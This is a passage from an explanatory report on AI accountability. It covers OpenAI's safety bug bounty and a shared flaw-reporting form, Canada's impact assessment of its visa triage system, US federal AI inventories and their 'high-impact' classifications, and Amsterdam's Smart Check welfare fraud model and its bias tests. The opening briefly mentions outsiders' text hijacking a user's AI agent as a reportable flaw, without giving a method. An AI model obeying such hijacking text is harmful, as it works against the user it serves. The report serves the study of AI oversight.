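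OpenAI widened what it pays for on 26 March 2026, when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for serious abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The programme is close to what the 34 authors had requested, but narrower. For example, OpenAI accepts reports of outsiders' text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time. Like the $500 tier at DEF CON, this threshold screens out flukes, but it would also exclude a hijack that works one time in ten, which might be good enough for an attacker with many potential victims. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported that general ways around the content rules are out of scope unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

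*FLARE-AI* presents a working version of the standard form, which has six required questions and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several organisations have committed to receive its reports. The form does much of the routing that the 34 authors wanted from their coordination centre, but it keeps no central file of reports and can't make recipients act on them.

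The form's designers wrote in mid-2026 that "Flaw reporting for AI is not working at present." Of the 12 existing reporting systems they surveyed, three allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. They had tested early versions of the form with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They still considered legal protection for good-faith testers essential.

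## Canada's impact assessment of its visa triage system

Canadian federal departments must write an impact assessment before they let software make or support a decision about a person. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event apparently had no such assessment of whom each chatbot might hurt. The Canadian requirement is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is overseen by the secretariat of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages government administration. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the directive dates from March 2019 and has applied to all new systems since April 2020. Similar requirements for US federal agencies and in the European Union's AI Act came years later.

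The directive covers any tool or statistical model that officials use to make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". It applies even if the tool isn't AI or makes only part of the decision. The client doesn't have to be Canadian or live in Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so the rules protect foreigners who apply for a visa from abroad.

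Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, told Parliament in *Q-1772* (2023) that it had published seven assessments by December 2023. One covers the system that sorts visitor visa applications.

### From answers to safeguards

The assessment is an online questionnaire. Its current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Each answer carries points, up to 169 for risk (the raw impact score) and up to 77 for mitigation. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, deducts 15% from its raw score. With *R* for the raw score and *M* for the mitigation score,

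current score = 0.85 × *R* if *M* ≥ 0.8 × 77, and *R* otherwise.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. The table lists the main safeguards from the directive's 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and monitoring, among other things.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
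|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Explanation | General, on a website | To the client, with any refusal | To the client, with any refusal | To the client, with any refusal |
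| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the outcomes afterwards, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish the assessment. They fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built.

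The 15% deduction can move a system to a lower level. A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns enough mitigation points by adopting other safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That is Level II, where the directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision.

The instructions also tell officials to pick the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This seems backwards, since a department that knows little about its own system probably needs more scrutiny.

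### Adding up the points

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) shows the points for each answer for a related project, a pair of tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. These tools are simpler than the visa system because staff wrote all the rules without machine learning. But they do much the same job, and IRCC rated both the work permit project and the visa system Level II.

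| What the answers concerned | Points |
|---|---|
| Public scrutiny, high stakes and the cost of not automating | 9 |
| The kind of decision and the tools' part in it | 13 |
| How long effects last and whether anyone can reverse them | 3 |
| Effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment | 5 |
| Personal data, its sources and links to other computer systems | 22 |
| **Raw impact score** | **52** |

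The mitigation score was 35, and IRCC took no deduction, so the current score was also 52. IRCC used an older version of the questionnaire, but today's maximum score of 169 can illustrate the last step. Dividing 52 by 169 gives 31%, which is Level II. With the deduction, the score would have been 44.2, or 26%, just inside the same level.

The five answers about effects on people and the environment added five points altogether, only one more than the four points for using data from several sources. If IRCC had scored each of the five answers three points higher, the total score would have been 67. That is 40% of the current maximum and still Level II, so no extra safeguards would have been required.

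IRCC agreed that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but it expected "little to no impact" on applicants' rights or economic interests because the tools can only approve a person's eligibility, not refuse anyone. In its answers about risk, IRCC mentions delay only as a problem that automation will solve. It doesn't discuss applicants whose applications the tools set aside for ordinary processing while others go ahead.

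The answers on openness are odd too. IRCC withholds the tools' rules from the public to "safeguard the integrity of the immigration system". But the question about secrecy is only whether the algorithm is a trade secret. IRCC answered no and scored zero.

### How the visa system sorts people

Much of what outsiders know about the visa system comes from documents that lawyers obtained through access-to-information requests and court cases. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* uses these documents to trace the system's history. IRCC tried the system on online applications from China in 2017, extended it to all of them in 2018 and began a pilot in India the same year. In January 2022 the department announced that it would use the system for every visitor visa application from outside Canada. By then the system had processed more than 1 million applications, and routine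 ones went through the eligibility check 87% faster, according to IRCC (2022).

The system sorts applications using two sets of rules. Officers in Beijing wrote the first set for China, drawing on statistics, trends and past files. Software produced the second by looking for patterns in earlier decisions. It builds a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that divides applications into smaller and smaller groups. In a hypothetical example, the tree might first separate people who have visited Canada from those who haven't, then divide each group by whether the applicant owns a home. If officers approved nearly everyone in one of the final groups, that combination of answers becomes a rule for approval.

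The real rules are secret, but IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that routine applications include some from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years.

When an application matches the rules, the system approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility, including security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the remaining applications in full. The documents that Meurrens Law cites describe tiers of low, medium and high risk, but IRCC prefers to say that it sorts applications by complexity.

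Training on past decisions creates a danger that Bellissimo Law Group raised in a brief to Parliament. If officers used to refuse people from some country more often than the evidence justified, the software would find few reliable patterns of approval among them. Fewer of them would then get the fast route, even though the system never refuses anyone.

### Testing, human review and recourse

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the visa system's official documents with what applicants wrote online. The assessment it describes resembles the one for work permits. IRCC rated the visa system Level II and expected "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. It described procedures for bias testing, audit trails and a log of when officers override the system, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials aren't public, so readers can't learn what the bias tests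 found.

IRCC stated that, as a quality check, staff monitor whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the work permit tools, and that this ensures the tools haven't introduced bias. The check would catch tools that approve people they shouldn't, but it would miss tools that keep leaving eligible people from one country out of the fast route, because those people never get an automatic approval to check.

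According to the visa assessment, officers make every refusal and every final decision, and they don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This is meant to stop the sorting from influencing them, although an officer who receives only the files that the system didn't approve could probably guess how they were sorted. IRCC justifies the low impact rating partly by the officers' role, but the directive doesn't require officers at Level II, the system's current rating. IRCC would, however, have to redo the assessment if it removed them, because the system's function would have changed.

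The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carried out the peer review. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the model every three months. They also looked at how the modellers had handled the small number of refusals in the data. If officers approve 90 of every 100 applications, a model that approves everyone is right 90% of the time but never identifies a refusal. The modellers therefore left out some of the approvals so that refusals made up a larger share of the training data. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex kinds of model, but IRCC sensibly kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

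But the review dates from 2018, before the directive existed and more than three years before IRCC published the assessment, so the reviewers can't have checked the assessment's answers. The system they reviewed handled applications from China and a pilot in India, not worldwide. The catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review "does not cover all considerations" in the directive. Das and colleagues add that it mainly evaluated the modelling, not how officers make decisions.

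Refused applicants get written reasons and can ask IRCC to reconsider, the department told New Canadian Media for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. They can also go to the Federal Court, which held in *Luk* (2024) that using algorithms to process applications isn't in itself unfair. Contesting the triage is harder. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told the same outlet that there is no formal way to challenge the classification itself, and that the records applicants can obtain don't include a simple note of whether triage played a part.

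### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, written between June 2021 and September 2025. A program converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar posts into 42 clusters. The researchers read through the clusters and kept the three specifically about visitor visas, which covered refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. They then coded the posts in these three clusters by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the collection. They compared the results with the assessment and the peer review and found three gaps.

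The first is in access to the decision logic. The official documents praise the decision tree as easy to interpret, but applicants never see it. In the post that gave the study its title, a forum user describes a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stopover and declared C$1,500 for it. IRCC refused the visa, partly because the friend's finances were "insufficient", and the user asked whether the sum was too small. Forum members answer such questions by comparing cases and offering tips, such as proving that you own property. This produces useful advice for people with common circumstances, but often not for people with unusual ones.

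Exposure also varies by country. IRCC presents its procedure as uniform, but applicants ask each other whether their passport, the visa office or an existing US visa will change how IRCC treats them. Das and colleagues found that the assessment mentions testing for gender bias but doesn't substantially address nationality or wealth.

The last gap concerns the burden of waiting. One user saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. Another, who was due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her. IRCC had already refused them once, and she feared a second refusal would count against them later. The assessment treats effects like these as moderate and reversible, but a later visa wouldn't have got her parents there for the birth.

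Posts like these are good evidence that official documents leave applicants' questions unanswered. Like incident reports, they can reveal a kind of burden but not how common it is, because people with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to post, and the collection did not include deleted posts. Das and colleagues accept this and treat the posts as individual accounts, not as a sample of public opinion.

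A person who has waited 270 days doesn't know whether the triage system, a staff shortage or a missing document caused the delay, and neither does anyone reading their post. Some of the quoted posters may not have been in the visitor visa queue. One was planning to apply for a "second permit" because of a job offer, which sounds like a work permit. The discussions about passports show that applicants suspect unequal treatment by country, but they don't establish that the system causes it.

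Das and colleagues also argue that the gains in speed go mostly to people whose cases were already simple. IRCC argues, at least in the work permit assessment, that automation frees officers to spend time on other applicants. Either claim could be true, and IRCC could settle the matter by publishing waiting times and approval rates for each tier and country, before and after the 2022 expansion. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

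### Why assessments miss harms, and why publishing them may still help

*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 Data & Society report by Moss, Watkins and colleagues, helps to explain how a department can complete the questionnaire properly and still overlook the harm caused by waiting. It distinguishes harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are what an institution has agreed to measure in their place. An airport's assessors might measure average noise in decibels, for example, while the harm is that a nurse on night shifts can't sleep during the day. The airport is accountable for the noise level it measures, so the nurse's lost sleep counts only if somebody builds it into the measure. Moss and colleagues therefore want affected people to help decide what counts as an impact.

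IRCC had to answer questions about rights, health and economic interests, and it answered them for the software alone. Because the software only approves people, it seemed to hurt nobody. But applicants go through the whole process, including months in a queue that the software helped to arrange.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the American law professor Andrew Selbst identifies two aims for rules requiring impact assessments. They should make the builders who fill in the forms think about harm early enough to change their plans, and they should create a record that outsiders can learn from. The first aim depends on the builders' good faith, because they know the system best. But builders also want to finish the project and avoid liability, so a serious inquiry can become mere paperwork. Selbst was writing mainly about companies. IRCC, as a government department,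 had no profits to protect, but it had a backlog to clear and, by its own account, worked in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation.

Selbst thinks an assessment can achieve the second aim even if it partly fails at the first, and this is the best defence of Canada's system. A published assessment commits the department to statements that other people can test. Das and colleagues could not have shown that IRCC rated the effects as small if IRCC had not put the rating in writing. Lawyers can use the assessments too. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how IRCC's systems affect his clients.

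The defence works only where an assessment exists and is specific enough to dispute. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists several triage tools that need no assessment because, in the department's view, they neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. One of them sorts study permit applications. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated low study permit approval rates among French-speaking applicants from Africa and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Nothing shows that the triage tool contributed, but critics who want to find out have no published assessment to start from.

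### Which links the rules require

Canada's rules are strictest about publication. Departments must publish the assessment before launch and, from Level II up, the peer review or a plain-language summary of it. Both documents for the visa system are under the same catalogue entry, so readers can tell they belong together. Departments don't have to publish the results of bias tests there.

The assessment only partly shapes the test plan. The impact level determines how many experts must review a system, and the assessment is one of the documents they examine. But departments must test for bias at every impact level, and the 2023 text doesn't require them to test for the specific risks they recorded in the assessment.

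The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, released in January 2025, sets out a procedure for getting from a test finding to a fix or a revised assessment. Reviewers first check the answers in the impact assessment against the evidence. If they find an error that calls for an update, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. The department then responds to the final report with corrections and commitments, and the senior official responsible for the programme considers both documents before launch. The guide encourages departments to publish their response but doesn't require it. The visa system was reviewed before the guide was released, so this procedure didn't apply.

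The link from incidents back to the assessment is the weakest. Departments must update an assessment on a schedule they choose and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that monitoring results can inform these reviews, so a department could consider any complaints and errors it tracks. But neither the 2023 directive nor the secretariat's guidance of May 2026 makes a complaint, an error or a lost court case a reason to reopen the assessment. The Open Government Portal shows that IRCC released the visa record on 21 January 2022 and that it was modified on 27 January 2025, but not what changed or why.

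## Impact assessments in the US federal inventory of AI uses

Canada scores every system its directive covers and uses the score to determine which safeguards apply. In the United States, officials first decide whether a use of AI is serious enough to need an impact assessment, so most uses don't require one.

A 2020 executive order and a later statute require federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, to list their uses of AI every year. Agencies also classify each use, and only uses in the highest class require them to assess the impact, monitor the use and let affected people appeal.

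### How agencies classify a use

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). Agencies had to label each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. A year later, President Trump's budget director replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), which merged the labels into a single class, "high-impact".

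The test changed little. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, health or access to a job. The 2025 memorandum presumes that 15 kinds of use meet this test, including diagnosing patients, assessing criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use on the list doesn't meet the test must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

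Before deploying a high-impact use, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the results it expects in the real world. Agencies buy many systems from vendors and may not have access to the code, model or data. If they don't, they must query the system and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. This testing could include red teaming, but Vought doesn't require anyone to try to make the system fail.

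The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, its data, its possible effects on privacy and rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The rules don't require testers to start from the risks in the assessment. A footnote states that each practice "can function independently from the other risk management practices". The footnote is meant to keep the other practices in force if a court strikes one down, but it also describes how loosely the rules connect them.

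OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine extra questions for fully deployed high-impact uses, including whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. The public can see the answer in the inventory but, unlike in Canada, cannot see the assessment itself.

### Following the same uses from year to year

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) counted 710 entries in the inventory for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Part of the growth comes from more agencies reporting. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that 21 agencies submitted uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025.

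The inventories have no lasting identifiers, so the researchers had to work out which entries described the same system. They first linked entries with matching titles. For the rest, a program compared pairs from the same agency and gave each a score:

similarity = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. An algorithm picked the best partner for each entry, and one researcher checked the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles or descriptions. The check was necessary because scores alone couldn't separate good matches from bad ones. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51 and were the same system. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 and were not.

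Of the AI uses in the 2024 inventory, 1,332 could be matched to entries in the 2025 inventory. The other 801 may have ended or only changed names, so the results cover only the uses that agencies described consistently enough to trace.

| Class in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
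| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other (15) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses in the top classes in 2024, 44 (about one in six) were outside the high-impact class in 2025. Agencies had to give a written reason for the 16 listed in the "presumed" column but not for the 28 listed directly as "not high-impact", and they gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

The written reasons were often no more informative. In the 2025 inventory, 109 entries explained why a use presumed to be high-impact was not, but there were only 69 different explanations among them. All 32 entries from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which restated the definition. One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the top class in 2025 even though it described the outputs in the same words as in 2024. The department had left the question about an impact assessment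 blank in 2024, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer it.

Some of the 44 changes may correct overly cautious classifications from 2024. But some classifications are hard to reconcile. PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies also differ widely in how often they class a use as high-impact. The federal technology news site FedScoop reported in *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* that the Department of Health and Human Services had two high-impact uses among nearly 450. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the share was 59%. One of the health department's tools extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department had previously classed it as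 safety-impacting, but decided in 2025 that it wasn't high-impact because it only pulls out key facts and isn't a principal basis for decisions.

### Missing records and missing safeguards

Even when a use stayed in the same class, agencies sometimes answered a question about it in one year but not the other. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and the VA accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. For example, the VA reported in 2024 that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that question blank, with no sign that the system had changed.

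A blank like this may mean only that the agency didn't record a safeguard it has. The study found that agencies reported established training for the staff who act on the AI's output in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41 of 227. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress for all of its uses. The VA left the question blank for all of its uses, so its staff may have had training that wasn't recorded. The VA seems to account for 94 of the 227 uses, and without them the share would be about 31%, which is still low.

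A completed answer can be just as uninformative. In many entries, the Justice Department answered the questions about safeguards by stating that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices, without identifying any safeguard.

An agency's own admission is strong evidence that a safeguard is missing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the app had been in use since May 2025. In January 2026 the inventory still listed the app as having an unfinished impact assessment, no fail-safe and no appeal process.

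OMB can also remove a record by dropping a question. In 2024 it asked whether a rights- or safety-impacting system could act without direct human involvement in a way that might significantly affect people, and more than 60% of answers were no. The 2025 inventory omitted the question. A reader who has only the latest inventory can't tell why an answer disappeared. As Das and colleagues point out, OMB may have removed the question, the agency may have reclassified the use or left a blank, or the use itself may have changed.

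### What a low classification switches off

A deeper problem is that officials classify a use before anyone has to assess its impact, so they rely on what they already know. If they place it below the threshold, the memorandum does not require a test before launch, an impact assessment or monitoring, which are the main ways the agency could learn that the classification was wrong. A hiring tool that ranks older applicants too low, for example, could stay below the threshold because nobody has checked its rankings by age.

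The words "principal basis" make this more likely for tools that advise or sort. Das and colleagues found that almost half of the inventory's triage tools were high-impact. For the rest, a person makes each final decision, but the tool influences which cases get a quick answer and which get scrutiny. Canada's visa system raised the same issue.

The federal personnel office tried to clarify when AI used in hiring is high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advised agencies that AI résumé screening is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. If officials only approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

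This distinction is sensible, but applying it takes evidence about how officials behave when they are busy, and an agency that has assumed independent review may never collect it. A low classification removes the impact assessment and the general duty to monitor for harm. The guidance still calls for sample checks of accuracy and keeps other duties in force, including checks on veterans' preference and an auditable record of each hire.

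Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to this part of the guidance in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), arguing that the minimum safeguards may not apply to a tool that summarises a candidate and makes a recommendation strongly affecting who gets the job.

There is still a good case for a threshold, because the inventory includes many modest uses, such as help with writing code. Suppose an impact assessment took one person a week. Assessing all 3,611 entries would take that person about 70 years, compared with a little over four for the 227 deployed high-impact uses. Staff who had to assess everything would probably do it badly, and the serious cases would get less attention.

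Caution also has drawbacks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argues that agencies have been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard while federal hiring takes 87 days on average. Anex-Ries replies that the high-impact label doesn't forbid a use and only requires safeguards, a point Kupor also makes.

The dispute is therefore mostly about who checks the classification. Das and colleagues want agencies to explain every move into or out of the top class, name the office responsible and state whether the system or only the criteria changed. This would take far less work than assessing every use. Agencies could also fully assess a random sample of uses below the threshold to see how often they misclassify such uses.

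### The April 2026 deadline

Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if they meet some other conditions, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

Compliance was uneven across agencies. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies that April for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department reported full compliance. The VA filled in all nine answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment, which exempted them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

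Other agencies reduced the requirements they had to meet by reclassifying AI uses. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact class, which seems reasonable for general office software, but it did not publicly explain the change. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates.

Homeland Security's July update filled in most of the missing answers but removed some others, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason and deleted its safeguard answers. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its answers as well. All the deleted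 answers had read "in progress". The update also did not show whether the department had stopped using any non-compliant tools between April and July, as the memorandum required.

### Whether an incident has changed a classification

No agency has publicly given an incident as its reason for any of these reclassifications. In its July update, Homeland Security raised only one tool to high-impact, an airport security tool called Answer Engine, and gave no reason.

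The inventory's closest apparent link to an incident involves hiring at ICE. In January 2026, NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool had sent recruits to offices without training. The inventory listed an ICE résumé screener that went into use that month, but FedScoop couldn't establish that it was the same tool. ICE had retired the listed tool by July without stating a reason. Even if the error led to the retirement, it didn't change the tool's classification, which was already high-impact.

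Under Vought's memorandum, a chief AI officer may reconsider a classification at any time, and agencies must plan to reassess high-impact systems periodically and after significant modifications. The rules don't require either step after a complaint or an injury. The duty to monitor might reveal an incident, but it applies only to uses that are already high-impact.

In September 2026, however, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, challenged the agency's classification of a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted a recommendation to develop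 a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but this doesn't commit it to reclassifying the pilot.

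## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

A US agency doesn't have to assess a use of AI that it classifies as below the high-impact threshold. Amsterdam evaluated Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, much more thoroughly. Between 2019 and 2023, the city assessed the model's impact, consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias, made a correction, published a register entry and tried the model on real applicants before dropping the project.

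The city had reasons to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review investigation, adds that Amsterdam had used a crude "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

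### How the model worked

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first review, flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

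The model used 15 data points about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised a score.

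Any application that scored above 0.56 was flagged and sent to the investigations department, but not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the final decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so prejudice in past decisions could pass into the model, as with Canada's visa system. The cases were also unrepresentative of beneficiaries. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

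### The advice to stop

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. It did not get approval from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefits recipients, advocates and others who represented the people Smart Check would score.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Over three meetings, its members got the city to make changes, including using fewer variables and removing age. But they still objected to the project itself, and in March 2022 they wrote that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If that figure held in the later pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications to look for about 48 fraudulent ones.

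The city went ahead, as the rules allowed. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the council, let its members give advice whether or not they were asked. It required the mayor and aldermen, who run the city, to weigh that advice "expressly", but not to follow it, delay the project or publish their reasons for going ahead.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

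The analytics team ran the first model in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. To judge the results, the city had to decide what "fair" meant. Red teaming handles disputed questions like this badly. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures of fairness, using the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
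|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants who need no investigation does it flag anyway? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

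Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That measure follows from the first two:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate.

Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags about 346. Of those flags, 39.6% are wrong, so 137 people face a needless investigation. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flags about 530, a third of them wrongly, or 177 people. A non-Dutch applicant is therefore about 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though each flag is more likely to be correct for this group, because the model flags so many more of them.

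Now suppose the city had corrected the model perfectly by its own measure, so that it wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group. The false positive rate would still differ, because

false positive rate = false positive share ÷ share of applicants who need no investigation.

The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Among these applicants, the chance of being flagged would therefore be 26% for the Dutch (13.7 ÷ 53) and 34% for the non-Dutch (13.7 ÷ 40.3). The two measures can agree only if both groups have the same share of applicants who need no investigation, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly. Those shares come from staff judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

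### Correcting the model

In the first results, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers' bias was in the opposite direction, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

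The team knew that the project would end unless it could fix the model, and tried reweighting, a technique that gives each past case a weight so that it counts for more or less than one case during training. For example, the training data might contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as 1.25, the labels in that group balance at 50 and 50. Swapping the two weights balances the Western group. The model is then less likely to learn to treat data points that correlate with nationality as warning signs.

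Amsterdam weighted its cases in these directions, and the method worked by the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

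Nobody at the city had noticed the problem for parents. A spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. The omission is surprising because Amsterdam's old scorecard had treated parenthood as a sign of risk. The national scandals did make officials test for bias against migrants, so past harm had some influence on the new tests, but that influence didn't extend to parents.

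Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, read the plans in February 2023 and objected to reweighting in a letter. He argued that correcting for migration background overall wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background. One could keep dividing people into smaller groups, and bias in the smallest would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

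In earlier tests, a wrong flag had no consequences for the applicant, but in the 2023 pilot it could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the register lists it as April to July.

| | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women | The baseline |
| Original model | 29% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men | Overall, more biased against vulnerable groups than caseworkers |
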